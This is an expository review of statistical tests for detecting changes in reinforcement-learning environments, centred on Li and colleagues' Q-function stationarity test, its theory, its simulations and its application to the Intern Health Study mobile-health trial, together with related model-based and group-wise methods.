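It is the difference between what the subject's next step turned out to be worth and what the Q-function predicted. Let φ(a, s) be the list of basis functions for action a, with zeros in the places that belong to other actions. For a segment with n recorded transitions, Li and colleagues proved that

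Q̂(a, s) − Q(a, s) ≈ φ(a, s)ᵀ W⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ φ(A_{i,t}, S_{i,t}) δ_{i,t}

where W is the expected average over the segment of φ(A, S)[φ(A, S) − γ φ(π(S′), S′)]ᵀ and π is the optimal policy. The inverse of W converts an error in one step's reward into an error in long-run value. In the app example, if prompting is the better action and its average reward is too high by 0.1, its Q-value is too high by 0.2. Li and colleagues say that nobody had previously derived the limiting distribution of a Q-function estimated by fitted Q-iteration.

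The Bellman equation implies that each δ has mean zero given the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A running sum of such terms is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. A central limit theorem for martingales shows that the sum is approximately normal in large samples, even if the terms are not independent or identically distributed. The test needs this because successive states of one subject depend on each other. In their proof, Li and colleagues join all the subjects' steps end to end into one long sequence.

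The bootstrap simulates this sum. The analyst computes an estimated temporal-difference error for every step, multiplies each one by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and puts the products through the same formula. Because the multipliers have mean zero and variance one, the simulated differences centre on zero and have about the same spread as the real ones. Each segment's errors come from its own Q-estimate, so a change that falls exactly at the split does not inflate them. The analyst repeats the draw many times and computes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one.

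In the example, the errors for the four prompts at u = 4 are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the errors for the silent days are zero. Suppose the multipliers for the prompts are 1.2, −0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. The products then average 0.4 before the split and −0.2 after it. These averages give simulated Q-errors for prompting of 0.8 before the split and −0.2 after it, and for silence of 0.4 before and 0 after. The weighted average difference is 0.35. With the same multipliers, the split at 5 gives 0.44 and the split at 3 gives 0.34, so the simulated statistic for this draw is the largest of these values, 0.44.

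The multiplier bootstrap reuses the original fits and only draws new random numbers, so it requires no further runs of fitted Q-iteration. A record of 100 steps with ε = 0.1 has 79 candidate times, each needing two fits, for a total of 158. With the 2,000 bootstrap samples that Li and colleagues used, an ordinary bootstrap, which refits the model to each resampled data set, would need 316,000 fits.

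The bootstrap also overstates the evidence of a change in this example because the sample is so small. Fewer than 4 bootstrap draws in 1,000 reach the observed value of 1.00. Yet if nothing had changed, the four prompt rewards could have come in any order, and in a third of the 24 possible orders the two highest rewards are in the same half of the record and the average statistic is at least 1.00. The bootstrap draws are too low because a fit to only two prompts follows them too closely and leaves errors that are too small. This problem disappears with enough data per segment.

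### Size and power

How much data is enough is the subject of the size theorem. It bounds the largest gap between the distribution of the statistic and that of its bootstrap copies when the optimal Q-function is constant. If the gap tends to zero, the type-I error tends to the chosen level. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for the average and the plain maximum is

√L / [(1 − γ)^{3/4} (εNT)^{1/8}] + L^{−p/d} √(NT) / (1 − γ)²

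The first term is the error of the normal approximation. The second arises because L basis functions cannot reproduce the Q-function exactly. N and T appear only as the product NT, so the theorem covers both many subjects with short records and a few subjects with long ones. Both terms grow with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps over which rewards matter. For the normalised statistic, the first term is smaller, with L^{1/4} and (1 − γ)^{1/4}, but the second has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. Li and colleagues attribute the normalised test's higher type-I error to this larger second term, which dominates when the Q-function is not very smooth.

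These rates are slow. Because of the power 1/8, halving the first term takes 256 times as much data if L stays fixed. For 25 subjects, 100 steps, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that term is at least 2.8 even with all constants set to 1, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The theorem therefore shows that the test is asymptotically valid, but evidence that it works at realistic sample sizes has to come from simulation. For the average statistic, the proof also assumes that a rescaled bootstrap statistic has a bounded density, which the theorem does not list as a condition.

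The first term vanishes only if L grows more slowly than (NT)^{1/4}, and the second only if L grows faster than (NT)^{d/(2p)}. L can meet both conditions only when p is greater than 2d. Li and colleagues call their smoothness conditions mild because p can be small, but the four state variables of the intern study would require more than eight derivatives.

L does not have to grow that fast if the model and the behaviour policy are both constant, because the approximation errors before and after the split are then equal and cancel in the difference. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues give this as the reason why the test is not very sensitive to L. However, the cancellation is not guaranteed when the transitions or the behaviour policy change but the optimal Q-function stays the same. Those are the cases in which a test of the Q-function should differ from a test of the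 model or of the raw data. Cross-validation does not help there either, because it balances approximation error against noise, while the theorem requires the approximation error to be much smaller than the noise.

The power theorem is about a single change point at which the optimal Q-function jumps, with the change outside the excluded ends. Let Δ_1 be the average size of the jump over the state-action pairs in the data and Δ_∞ its largest size. Again without logarithmic factors, the average test detects the change with probability approaching 1 if Δ_1 is much larger than

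(1 − γ)^{−2} [ √(L/(εNT)) + L^{−p/d} ]

The condition for the plain maximum is the same, with Δ_∞ in place of Δ_1. For the normalised maximum, the factor (1 − γ)^{−2} applies only to the first term in the bracket, so smaller jumps suffice. When noise is the main limit, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the jump size, as it does for the GLR detector.

A longer horizon makes detection harder. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the required jump in the Q-function quadruples. The effect of a permanent reward change on the Q-function at most doubles, so the smallest reward change that the test is guaranteed to detect under the theorem still doubles.

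### Demanding assumptions

The theorems assume that every state has a unique best action, better than the second best by at least some fixed positive margin. This assumption matters because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions. With such a margin, small estimation errors do not change which action is best, and the Q-estimate behaves like a linear function of the data. When two actions are nearly tied for best, noise can change which one has the higher estimate, and the normal approximation can fail.

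Taken literally, this assumption allows only problems in which the same action is best in every state, where a policy is hardly needed. The theory assumes that the states fill a continuous range and that the Q-functions are continuous. If one action is best in some states and another is best elsewhere, the two must be equally good at some state in between, and the margin there is zero.

Li and colleagues propose to relax this condition by splitting the data. The analyst estimates the optimal policy from some of the subjects and runs the test on the rest. The policy is fixed before the test, so noise in the test data no longer affects the choice of the best action. The condition then requires only that near-ties between actions are rare. Splitting the data reduces the test's power. If half of the subjects are used for each task, the jump must be about 1.4 times as large for the same guarantee.

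Newer work on a related problem, estimating the value of the optimal policy, handles ties without splitting the data in this way. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) replaces the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the better actions and is a smooth function of the estimates. The amount of smoothing shrinks as data accumulate. With ties, the limiting distribution is the same as for a policy that picks at random among the best actions. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) obtains a normal limit of the same kind for recorded trajectories, under conditions on the smoothing bias that it calls "deliberately restrictive". *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses smoothing and covers both fixed and growing horizons. These results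 concern a single number, the value of the best policy, whereas a stationarity test would need a similar result for the difference between two Q-functions at all splits simultaneously.

The theorems also require the behaviour policy to cover the optimal one, which is much stricter than requiring some data on every action. Li and colleagues note that this condition holds if the subjects' actions were optimal except for a random choice in at most a fraction 1 − γ² of decisions, which is 19% for γ = 0.9. If one action is best in every state, the condition fails unless the behaviour policy chose that action with a probability above γ², or 81%. In the intern study, the app sent an activity message with probability 1/4 and no message with probability 3/4. Li and colleagues expect the study to satisfy the condition, but neither probability reaches 81%, so the condition and the margin assumption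 cannot both hold. The test may still be valid, because the condition is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary.

The influence of the starting state must also fade over time. If two copies of the process start in different states but receive the same actions and random shocks, the distance between them must on average shrink by a fixed factor at every step. A process in which the next state is half the current one plus noise meets this condition. A random walk does not, and neither does a machine whose wear accumulates without repair. Li and colleagues need this condition to show that averages over a changing process converge.

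Finally, the subjects must be independent of one another and follow the same process. Independence is doubtful in the study that motivated the test. In *Generalized Fitted Q-Iteration with Clustered Data*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that interns at the same institution, who share curricula, working conditions and colleagues, have correlated step counts even after adjusting for the messages and other observations. They developed a version of fitted Q-iteration that models the correlation within each cluster. In their experiments it reduced regret by about 10% when the correlation was weak and by about 80% when it was strong.

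Hu and colleagues explain that ignoring the correlation makes policy learning less efficient, but ordinary fitted Q-iteration still converges to the right answer. A test, however, would reject too often, because the bootstrap gives every intern separate multipliers and so treats shared shocks as independent. With ten interns per institution and a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, the true variance of an average is 1.45 times what independence implies, so the simulated statistics would be too small. Giving all interns at one institution the same multiplier in a given week would be a natural fix for shocks that last one week. It would not account for lasting differences between institutions, which also break the Markov property unless the state includes them.

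### Rejection rates in simulations

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on four artificial processes with one state variable S and two actions, chosen by coin toss. Each record had T = 100 steps, with the change point at step 50. In the smooth scenarios, the functions began to change before step 50 and reached their final form at that step.

| Scenario | Next state | Reward | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
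| 1 | 0.5AS + noise | −1.5AS, later AS | Abrupt |
| 2 | 0.5AS + noise | −1.5AS, later AS | Smooth |
| 3 | −0.5AS + noise, later 0.5AS + noise | 0.25AS² + 4S | Abrupt |
| 4 | −0.5AS + noise, later 0.5AS + noise | 0.25AS² + 4S | Smooth |

They applied each test to the last κ steps of the record, with κ running from 25 to 75 in increments of 5. The interval contains the change only if κ is above 50, so rejections at κ = 50 or below are type-I errors. They used 25 or 100 subjects, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, a significance level of 5%, and 100 replications of each setting.

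All three tests kept the type-I error near or below 5% in all four scenarios. Power rose with the number of subjects and with κ, as more steps from before the change entered the interval. The two maximum tests were slightly more powerful than the average test with 25 subjects, but the three were indistinguishable with 100.

Smooth changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones, most visibly at κ = 55. Only five steps of that interval come before step 50, and in the smooth scenarios they fall at the end of the transition, when the process is already close to its final form. Even an abrupt change is hard to detect at κ = 55, because it lies in the first tenth of the interval, where the test considers no candidate splits.

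These results are encouraging because the processes violate the assumptions of the theory. When S = 0, the two actions tie exactly because they give the same reward and the same distribution of next states. A coin toss also chooses each action only half the time, well below the 81% in the coverage condition. The test evidently works despite ties at a single point and behaviour that is far from optimal.

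The simulations give only a rough estimate of the type-I error. With 100 replications, the estimated rejection rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points when the true rate is 5%, so a test that rejects 8% of the time could easily pass. The simulated procedure also has a safety margin that is not part of the theory. The theorems assume splines, but Li and colleagues used waves with randomly drawn frequencies. To reduce the effect of that randomness, they ran each test with four different seeds and combined the p-values. Under their rule, a rejection at 5% requires at least one of the four p-values to be 0.005 or lower. If each run were perfectly calibrated, this would happen at most 2% of the time. The bootstrap could therefore reject noticeably too often in each run while the combined test still stayed under 5%.

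The choice among the three statistics made little difference. In most scenarios, any two of them gave the same result in more than 95% of replications, and the average and the plain maximum usually agreed in more than 97.5%. In most disagreements, only the normalised test rejected. Li and colleagues recommend the average or the plain maximum for scientific studies, where a false discovery is harmful. For learning a policy, they prefer the normalised test, because a missed change can lead to a bad policy, while a false detection only discards usable data.

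An analyst can also combine the p-values of all three tests. Fisher's method, which treats them as independent although they come from the same data, rejected too often. Two methods that allow for dependence, the Cauchy combination and a rule based on quantiles, controlled the type I error and had at least as much power as the individual tests. The gain in power was clearest in the scenarios with changing transitions, when the change was near the edge of the interval. Each statistic took less than a tenth of a second to compute for 100 subjects, so it is practical to use all three.

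The test failed in one simulation, which Li and colleagues modelled on the intern study, with 100 subjects, 50 time points, four state variables and an abrupt change in the transitions at time 25. When the interval started exactly at the change, the optimal Q-function was constant within it, but the tests rejected more often than they should have. Li and colleagues explain that the first few states after the change still reflect the old dynamics and are unlike the later ones. When the interval began five steps later, the type-I error was back under control. This mismatch between early and later states can keep approximation errors from cancelling between the two sides of a split, which may explain the false rejections. In practice, the test can indicate a further change when the states are only settling after the first.

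## Finding the latest change and learning a policy from the data after it

A rejection shows that the optimal Q-function changed somewhere in the interval, but not which data are still usable. Li and colleagues need to know this because they want researchers, when a study ends, to be able to give the same subjects the policy that does best until the environment next changes. Learning this "warm-up" policy requires the data from after the latest change, however many changes came before it.

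### Searching backwards from the present

The procedure tests a series of intervals that all end at the present time T. The analyst chooses increasing lengths κ_1 < κ_2 < … and tests the interval from T − κ_1 to T, then the one from T − κ_2 to T, and so on, until the test rejects stationarity. The estimated change point is the start of the last interval before the rejection, and the learner uses only the data from that point on. If the test never rejects, the learner uses the whole record.

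Suppose the record has 100 steps, the change came at step 50, and the test is run on the last 25 steps, then the last 30, 35 and so on up to 75. If the first rejection comes at length 55, the last accepted length is 50 and the estimate is correct. If the test lacks power and first rejects at 65, the estimate is step 40, and the learner mixes ten outdated steps with the fifty from after the change. If the test falsely rejects at 40, the estimate is step 65, and the learner discards fifteen usable steps.

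In the simulations with one state variable, which had this layout, the estimates clustered at step 50 when the change was abrupt and spread more widely when it was smooth, especially with only 25 subjects. In the simulation modelled on the intern study, they clustered at step 30, although the change came at step 25, because the false rejections at the true change point stopped the search one interval too soon. Li and colleagues call this a detection delay, but it is an error in dating the change rather than a wait for an alarm. The error leaves a fifth of the usable data unused. Their theorems cover the test on a single interval, so the evidence that the change point is estimated accurately comes from these simulations.

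The search can never return less than κ_1 steps of data, and its definition doesn't specify what to do if the test rejects stationarity on the shortest interval. A small κ_1 gives the test little data, while a large one may hide a recent change. To find all the past change points, an analyst can repeat the search on the data before the latest one. For records with many changes, Li and colleagues recommend testing as many lengths as possible.

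### Repeated tests and combined p-values

The search runs many tests at the 5% level, and any of them can reject falsely. For the intern data, Li and colleagues tried 14 lengths. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 51%. The true figure is lower because the intervals overlap heavily, but can be well above 5%. Testing each interval at 0.36% would bring the overall level back to 5% but considerably reduce power.

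Li and colleagues combine p-values across random seeds, not across intervals. This makes false rejections rarer on each interval, which indirectly helps the search.

It also makes large p-values hard to interpret. The combined p-value is ten times the 10% quantile of the individual p-values, capped at 1, so it equals 1 whenever that quantile is at least 0.1. This can happen even when nine in ten of the individual p-values are only slightly above 0.1. A combined p-value of 1 is therefore not strong evidence that nothing changed.

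### When old data are worth keeping

Discarding good data after a false rejection makes the learner's estimates noisier but not biased. Keeping data from before a change biases the estimates but makes them less noisy, and when the change is small, the reduction in noise may outweigh the bias.

Using data from before a change can reduce error if the change is small. Suppose a learner has 300 rewards for an action from before a change and 100 from after it, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the new rewards has a standard error of 0.1. Pooling all 400 cuts the standard error to 0.05 but adds a bias of three quarters of the change in mean reward. Pooling gives the smaller mean squared error if that change is below about 0.115, which is the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages.

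A 5% test sets a higher threshold than this. Even if the analyst knows where to split the data, the test rejects only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.226. It misses a true change of 0.2 59% of the time, and pooling the data then raises the typical error from 0.1 to 0.16. Searching over splits raises the critical value further. This is an argument for a less strict significance level in policy learning, where Li and colleagues likewise prefer the more powerful normalised statistic.

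### Learning in batches

The test needs recorded data, but a learner can apply it repeatedly while data accumulate. Li and colleagues describe this loop:

1. The agent acts for a while under its current policy and records a batch of data.
2. It searches backwards through the data recorded since the last change point it found.
3. It learns a new policy from the data after the latest change point. If the search finds no new one, it keeps the old starting point and adds the new batch.
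4. It collects the next batch with the new policy, except that with a small probability it takes a random action.

The random actions are a form of forced exploration, so that changes in neglected actions do not stay dormant.

The loop gives no guarantee on false alarms over time, because it runs new tests with every batch. A false alarm also makes the agent permanently discard earlier data, because later searches start from the last estimated change point. And since the behaviour policy changes from batch to batch, the loop needs the stricter conditions on the number of basis functions.

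### A simulated comparison

To see whether the procedure helps a learner, Li and colleagues simulated 200 subjects in the four scenarios they had used for the test. The agent started with 100 recorded steps, with actions chosen by coin toss and one change at step 50. It then acted until step 300 in batches of 15 steps. New changes came at random, on average once every 50 steps, and each reversed the effect of the action.

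In the first scenario, for example, the reward is 1.5δ times the state for action 1 and zero for action 0, where δ is the strength of the effect and is set to 1, 0.5 or 0.3. The best policy is to take action 1 when the state is positive. After a reversal, the reward for action 1 is −1.5δ times the state, so the old policy chooses the wrong action in every state.

They compared their procedure, using the average statistic, with six alternatives:

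- an oracle that knows the true change points but still has to learn each new policy from data
- a learner that uses all the data
- a learner that uses only the data after a random point in the newest batch
- the online Dirichlet change point method (ODCP), which looks for changes in the distribution of states and rewards
- model-based context detection (MBCD), which fits neural networks to the transitions and rewards
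- kernel weighting, which gives recent data more weight and detects nothing

All the methods learned their policies by fitted Q-iteration with decision trees, which Li and colleagues chose so that healthcare researchers could interpret the result. The methods therefore differ mainly in which data they keep or how they weight the data.

With strong effects, the procedure earned much more than the learner that used all the data. It beat the random cut in almost all cases and ODCP in most, and it generally did better than MBCD. It was "no worse and often better" than kernel weighting in most cases, but a kernel did better in some. The kernel results depended on the bandwidth, which a user would have to choose without knowing how often changes occur. At step 100, the positive bandwidths plotted have time scales ranging from 10 steps to 160, which is longer than the whole record.

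The method had little or no advantage over the oracle, as expected. Li and colleagues called the two comparable in the earlier version of the paper, which used batches of 25 steps. Errors in dating the changes therefore had little effect on reward here. Dynamic regret may still have been large, because the oracle also loses reward while it learns.

The advantage over the other methods nearly disappeared when the effects were weak. Judging by the scales of the plots, the differences in average reward per step ranged from about −0.2 to 0.4 with strong effects and from about 0 to 0.05 with weak ones. Some shrinkage is inevitable, since a wrong action loses less reward when δ is small. But the largest differences fell by a factor of about eight while δ fell by a factor of about three, perhaps because weak changes are also harder to detect.

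Li and colleagues conclude from the comparisons with the random cut and ODCP that finding the right change point is essential. The comparison with the random cut is weak evidence for this, because the random cut probably does worse mainly from having too little data. It keeps at most the last 15 steps, and with a change every 50 steps on average, those steps contain no change about 86% of the time. The comparison does show that a learner gains from keeping all the data since the latest change, not just the newest observations.

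The other two detectors, ODCP and MBCD, were also at a disadvantage. ODCP can raise an alarm when the agent's behaviour changes but the environment does not, and in this loop the behaviour changes after every batch. Li and colleagues set MBCD's alarm threshold at 100, which corresponds to a nominal false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. A lower threshold might have let it detect changes sooner.

In other respects the simulation was an easy test for all the detectors. The 200 subjects changed at the same moment, so each batch contained 3,000 observations. The reversals also affected actions that the current policy was taking, so every change affected the data.

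### The Intern Health Study

The study that motivated the method followed medical interns in the United States from 30 June to 28 December 2018. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which re-randomised 1,565 interns every week for 26 weeks. Each week, an intern was equally likely to be assigned activity notifications, mood notifications, sleep notifications or none. In a week with notifications, the app sent one on each day with probability one half.

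Li and colleagues reduced this to two actions, sending activity messages (probability 1/4) or not sending them (probability 3/4), so the second action includes weeks with messages about mood or sleep. The reward was the intern's average daily step count that week. The state consisted of the average step counts of the previous two weeks and the previous week's average sleep and mood.

They analysed three specialties separately, because work schedules differ and a change may come at different times for different people. They used the first 22 weeks to find changes and learn policies, and the last four to evaluate the policies, assuming that nothing changed in those weeks. The interval lengths ranged from 5 to 18 weeks, and the discount factor was 0.9 or 0.95.

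In emergency medicine, with 141 interns, the search accepted intervals of up to six weeks and rejected at seven. In paediatrics, with 211 interns, it accepted five weeks and rejected at six, so it returned the smallest amount of data possible. In both specialties the learner kept only about a quarter of the training record. In family practice, with 125 interns, the search rejected no interval, so the learner kept everything. Most of the p-values there were close to 1, as tends to happen when they are combined this way.

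The p-values in paediatrics fell as the interval grew and then rose again. If there had been only one change, adding more data from before it should normally have strengthened the evidence of a change. Li and colleagues infer that there were at least two changes, and that the period before the earlier one resembled the period after the later one.

For example, suppose a quantity was 0 until ten weeks ago, 1 for the next five weeks, and 0 for the last five, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each week. Over the last ten weeks, the largest weighted difference is 1.6 times its standard deviation. Over the last 14 weeks, it is only 1.0 times its standard deviation, because every split puts zeros and ones together on at least one side. If the quantity had been 1 in every week before the last five, the figure for 14 weeks would be 1.8.

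The explanation is plausible but not certain. The p-values in emergency medicine also rose at the longest intervals, and Li and colleagues attribute this to a limited effective sample size near the boundary rather than to a second change.

### What the policies are worth

Li and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the long-run reward of a policy without deploying it. The method works like fitted Q-iteration, but each regression uses the value of the action that the policy would take in the next state rather than the value of the best action. The table gives the estimates in steps per day, for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95.

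| Specialty | Data after the latest change | All data | Random change point | The trial's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 8,237 / 8,296 | 8,108 / 8,128 | 8,115 / 8,080 | 7,824 / 7,777 |
| Paediatrics | 7,883 / 7,849 | 7,925 / 7,960 | 7,808 / 7,815 | 7,731 / 7,721 |
| Family practice | 8,063 / 7,984 | 8,063 / 7,984 | 7,984 / 7,969 | 7,968 / 7,957 |

In emergency medicine, the policy learned only from data after the detected change yielded 129 to 168 more steps a day than the policy learned from all the data. In paediatrics it yielded 42 to 112 fewer. In family practice the search found no change, so the two policies are identical.

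Li and colleagues explain the loss in paediatrics as a trade-off between bias and variance. If the earliest weeks resembled the latest ones, the learner that used all the data had many more relevant observations, and only the weeks in between added bias. They suggest borrowing more from the past when the p-values are U-shaped and the two latest changes are close together. The backward search cannot do this because it keeps one unbroken stretch of data. It would need a way to detect when earlier conditions return, like the data reuse that Gafni and colleagues studied.

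Li and colleagues average their estimates over ten splits of the data but report no standard errors or confidence intervals. For a rough idea of the noise, NeCamp and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3,285 steps in the interns' weekly averages in the trial. In emergency medicine, the four evaluation weeks contain at most 564 intern-weeks, about 141 of them with activity messages. A simple comparison of weeks with and without these messages would have a standard error of about 320 steps a day. Adjusting for an intern's earlier step counts would reduce the standard error, but even half of it is about as large as the reported gain.

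The messages also had small effects. NeCamp and colleagues estimated that a week of activity notifications, compared with a week of none, added 165 steps a day for an intern who had averaged 5,625 the week before, and removed 60 for one who had averaged 12,100. Even this pattern depended on how they filled in missing data. The policy learned for emergency medicine supposedly beats the trial's own policy by 413 to 519 steps a day. The gain may be larger because effects build up when one active week leads to another, or because emergency medicine differs from the other specialties, but a gain this large needs more evidence.

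The effect of the messages may not have changed. NeCamp and colleagues found "no strong evidence" that it did across the whole trial. This is compatible with finding a change in the optimal Q-function, which would also change if interns walked less as winter approached. In that case, the old data could still help to decide when a message is useful, especially since the trial used the same randomisation throughout.

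The evaluation data also cover only four weeks, from 1 to 28 December. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, rewards matter over roughly 10 and 20 weeks, so fitted Q-evaluation has to extrapolate well beyond the data. The assumption of no further change is hard to accept because the four weeks included Christmas.

In the introduction to the earlier version, Li and colleagues put the benefit at an average of 100 additional steps a day in some specialties. In the published introduction, they mention a benefit in some specialties but give no figure. Averaged over all 477 interns in the three specialties, the estimates in the table show a gain from discarding old data of about 19 steps a day with a discount factor of 0.9, and less than one step with 0.95.

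## Tests of the transition and reward model, and of groups that change at different times

The test of the optimal Q-function cannot detect a change in the model that leaves the optimal values unchanged. Wang and colleagues detect such changes by testing whether the transition and reward functions themselves are constant. The Q-function test also assumes that all interns in a specialty follow the same process. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets people differ from one another and change at different times.

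### Why a test of the model needs two predictions

A test of the transition and reward model compares next states and rewards before and after a candidate time u, given the same current state and action. Holding the state and action fixed is difficult, and if it isn't done, a change in the policy that chooses the actions can look like a change in the model. The analyst can correct for this by predicting each outcome from the state and action, but poor predictions remove only part of the false change.

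Wang and colleagues describe their test as model-based and doubly robust. In statistics, a doubly robust procedure uses two estimated components and stays valid if either one is right. A textbook statistic for the machine, much simpler than a real study would need, shows how this works. For each breakdown, let Y be 1 if the machine works one step later and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if the breakdown came after u and 0 if it came before. The analyst estimates m(a), the success rate of repair a, and e(a), the share of repairs of type a that came after u. The statistic is the average over all breakdowns of

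(Y − m(a)) · (Z − e(a))

If neither repair has changed, Y and Z are unrelated among breakdowns with the same repair. The expected product for repair a is then the error in m(a) times the error in e(a), so it is zero if either error is zero.

Suppose the operator patched 50 of the first 100 breakdowns and 20 of the next 100, and called the technician for the rest. The table gives the expected value of the statistic for a good version of each component and for a bad version, which ignores the type of repair and uses one overall rate.

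| Prediction of success | Prediction of period | Nothing changed | Patches improved from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type of repair | By type of repair | 0 | 0.021 |
| Overall rate | By type of repair | 0 | 0.021 |
| By type of repair | Overall rate | 0 | 0.021 |
| Overall rate | Overall rate | 0.038 | 0.053 |

A bad component does no harm if the other is good. If both are bad, the statistic is 0.038 when nothing has changed, which is higher than a correct analysis gives for a large, real improvement.

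In practice both predictions are slightly wrong, but the resulting bias in the test depends on the product of their errors. With 10,000 observations, random noise in an average is of order 0.01, so a test that relied on one prediction would need its bias to be well below 0.01. With two predictions, errors somewhat below 0.1 in each are enough. Machine-learning methods can often reach this accuracy with many state variables, but they seldom get errors well below 0.01.

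Lecture slides by Chengchun Shi, a co-author of both stationarity tests, describe a full-scale version of the idea, also under the title *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. This version comes from an earlier test of the Markov property, and Shi lists the stationarity test among the follow-ups. If the process is Markov, the next state is unrelated to the previous one once the present state and action are known. The test therefore uses a "forward learner" to predict the next state from the present and a "backward learner" to predict the previous state and action from the present, then checks whether their errors are correlated. Both learners are random forests, which average many decision trees. They predict characteristic functions, averages of waves of the form exp(iμᵀS) that together determine the whole distribution of S, so the test can respond to a change in spread as well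 as in the mean. The statistic is the largest correlation over many such features, and a multiplier bootstrap supplies the critical value. The theorem requires each learner's error to shrink faster than (NT)^{−1/4}, which for 10,000 observations is 0.1, the value in the example.

The maximum over features matters because a single average can miss a change. If patches improve while the technician gets worse, the two contributions to the simple statistic have opposite signs and can cancel.

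Double robustness protects the type-I error but does not guarantee power. It also does not correct for a missing state variable. If patches fail more often on an ageing machine and nobody records its age, the success rate falls over time for the same recorded state and action. The test should then reject stationarity, even though the rules that govern the machine have not changed.

Wang and colleagues report that their test controls the type-I error and has high power, especially when the state has many dimensions. In their simulations and a mobile-health example, it located changes better and led to policies with higher long-term reward. According to Shi's slides, the test helped to find a better policy in the Intern Health Study, though gains there are hard to tell from noise. The test assumes "a certain degree of homogeneity" among subjects, an assumption that the method of Hu and colleagues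 addresses.

### Model-based and model-free tests compared

A model-based test can detect the new road that leads the van to an equally good site. It can also show where a change happened. When the machine's patches improve, every entry of the optimal Q-function changes, but in the model only the row for patching changes.

Testing the transition and reward functions also has technical advantages. These functions do not depend on a discount factor. Estimating them involves no maximum over actions, so tied actions, which undermine the normal approximation for the Q-estimate, are not a problem.

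A test of the model also raises alarms for changes that do not matter for decisions, such as the rise in the patch's success rate from 50% to 55%. With enough data, it will reject stationarity for any change, however small.

A model-based test also misses some changes if it uses a simple model. Suppose the analyst predicts next week's step count with a straight line and assumes constant noise. If the interns' activity becomes more erratic but keeps the same average, the line stays the same, even though the optimal policy may well change, for instance if rewards depend nonlinearly on the count.

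Li and colleagues avoid testing the model because the next state has as many components as the state itself, whereas Wang and colleagues present high-dimensional states as the strength of their test. These positions seem to conflict, but parameter counts support either one, depending on the form of the Q-function. With two actions and four state variables, a linear model has 40 coefficients for the mean of the next state, and a linear Q-function has 10. With 20 state variables, the counts are 840 and 42. But there is little reason to expect a Q-function to be linear, and the theory of Li and colleagues uses products of splines. With four splines per variable, that means 256 basis functions per action for four variables and about a trillion for 20.

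The choice of estimator is probably the deciding factor. Li and colleagues chose basis functions partly because the resulting Q-estimate has a known limiting distribution, which their bootstrap requires. A doubly robust test can use forests or neural networks, because multiplying the two errors removes most of the bias they introduce. A doubly robust test of the Q-function might also handle high dimensions. If so, the advantage that Wang and colleagues report comes as much from double robustness as from testing the model.

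### What a pooled test reports when groups differ

Both tests pool all subjects, which can cause problems. In a small example, twenty people receive prompts for ten weeks, and each week gives one measurement of the effect of prompting on each person, with a standard deviation of 1. The first group of ten dislikes the prompts through week 7 and then benefits from them. The second group benefits through week 3 and then tires of them.

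| Weeks | Effect in group 1 | Effect in group 2 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4–7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8–10 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The analyst searches backwards from week 10 using the GLR detector's statistic for normal data. A threshold of 5.3 keeps the chance of a false rejection on any one interval below 1%, whichever of the nine possible splits gives the largest statistic.

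Without noise, the statistic for group 1 alone is 3.75 for the last four weeks and 6.0 for the last five, so the search stops there and keeps four weeks of data, one more than it should. For group 2, the statistic is 4.4 for the last eight weeks and 7.8 for the last nine, so the search keeps eight weeks, again one too many. On the pooled data, the statistic peaks at 4.3 for the last seven weeks, so the test detects no change, although everyone's response to prompts has reversed. The learner then uses all ten weeks, estimates an average effect of −0.2, and stops prompting everyone, including the ten people who now benefit.

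With more data, the pooled statistic would exceed the threshold, but the learned policy would still be poor. Even if the test dated the latest change exactly, the learner would be left with data from weeks 8 to 10, when the average effect is zero, and would estimate that prompts have no effect on anyone. If both groups had reversed in the same week, the average effect would have been zero throughout, so a test of the average could not have detected the reversals with any amount of data.

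### Alternating between groups and change points

Knowing either the groups or each group's latest change would make it easy to find the other, so Hu and colleagues alternate between the two. Their procedure starts with a number of groups, K, and a guess at how many recent steps of each person's record are still valid.

1. It divides the subjects into K groups by their recent data, so that one transition model per group fits as well as possible.
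2. For each group, it searches backwards for the latest change and updates the number of valid steps.
3. It repeats both steps until the answers stop changing, at most ten times in the experiments.

A learner then fits a separate policy to each group's recent data, with any algorithm it likes.

In the first step, every subject has equal weight, however long the valid part of the record. In the second, the statistic for a split at u is

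LR(u) = ℓ_before(θ̂_before) + ℓ_after(θ̂_after) − ℓ_all(θ̂_all)

where each ℓ is the log-likelihood of the group's observed transitions in that period and each θ̂ is the parameter that fits the period best. (The main text of the paper prints the statistic with the opposite sign, but the proofs use this form.) The procedure rejects if the largest value over all splits exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues obtain the threshold by simulating the statistic 2,000 times on pure noise and taking the value that 1% of the simulations exceed. Reward enters only if the analyst includes it in the state, as they do for the interns' step counts. Other methods can take the place of either step, including the test of the optimal Q-function.

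Hu and colleagues assume that each person's transitions have been constant for some time up to the present and that people in the same group now have the same transitions. They assume nothing about what happened before that, so two groups may have merged, split or swapped behaviour. In their example, COVID-19 spread more slowly among the people vaccinated first, until the others caught up.

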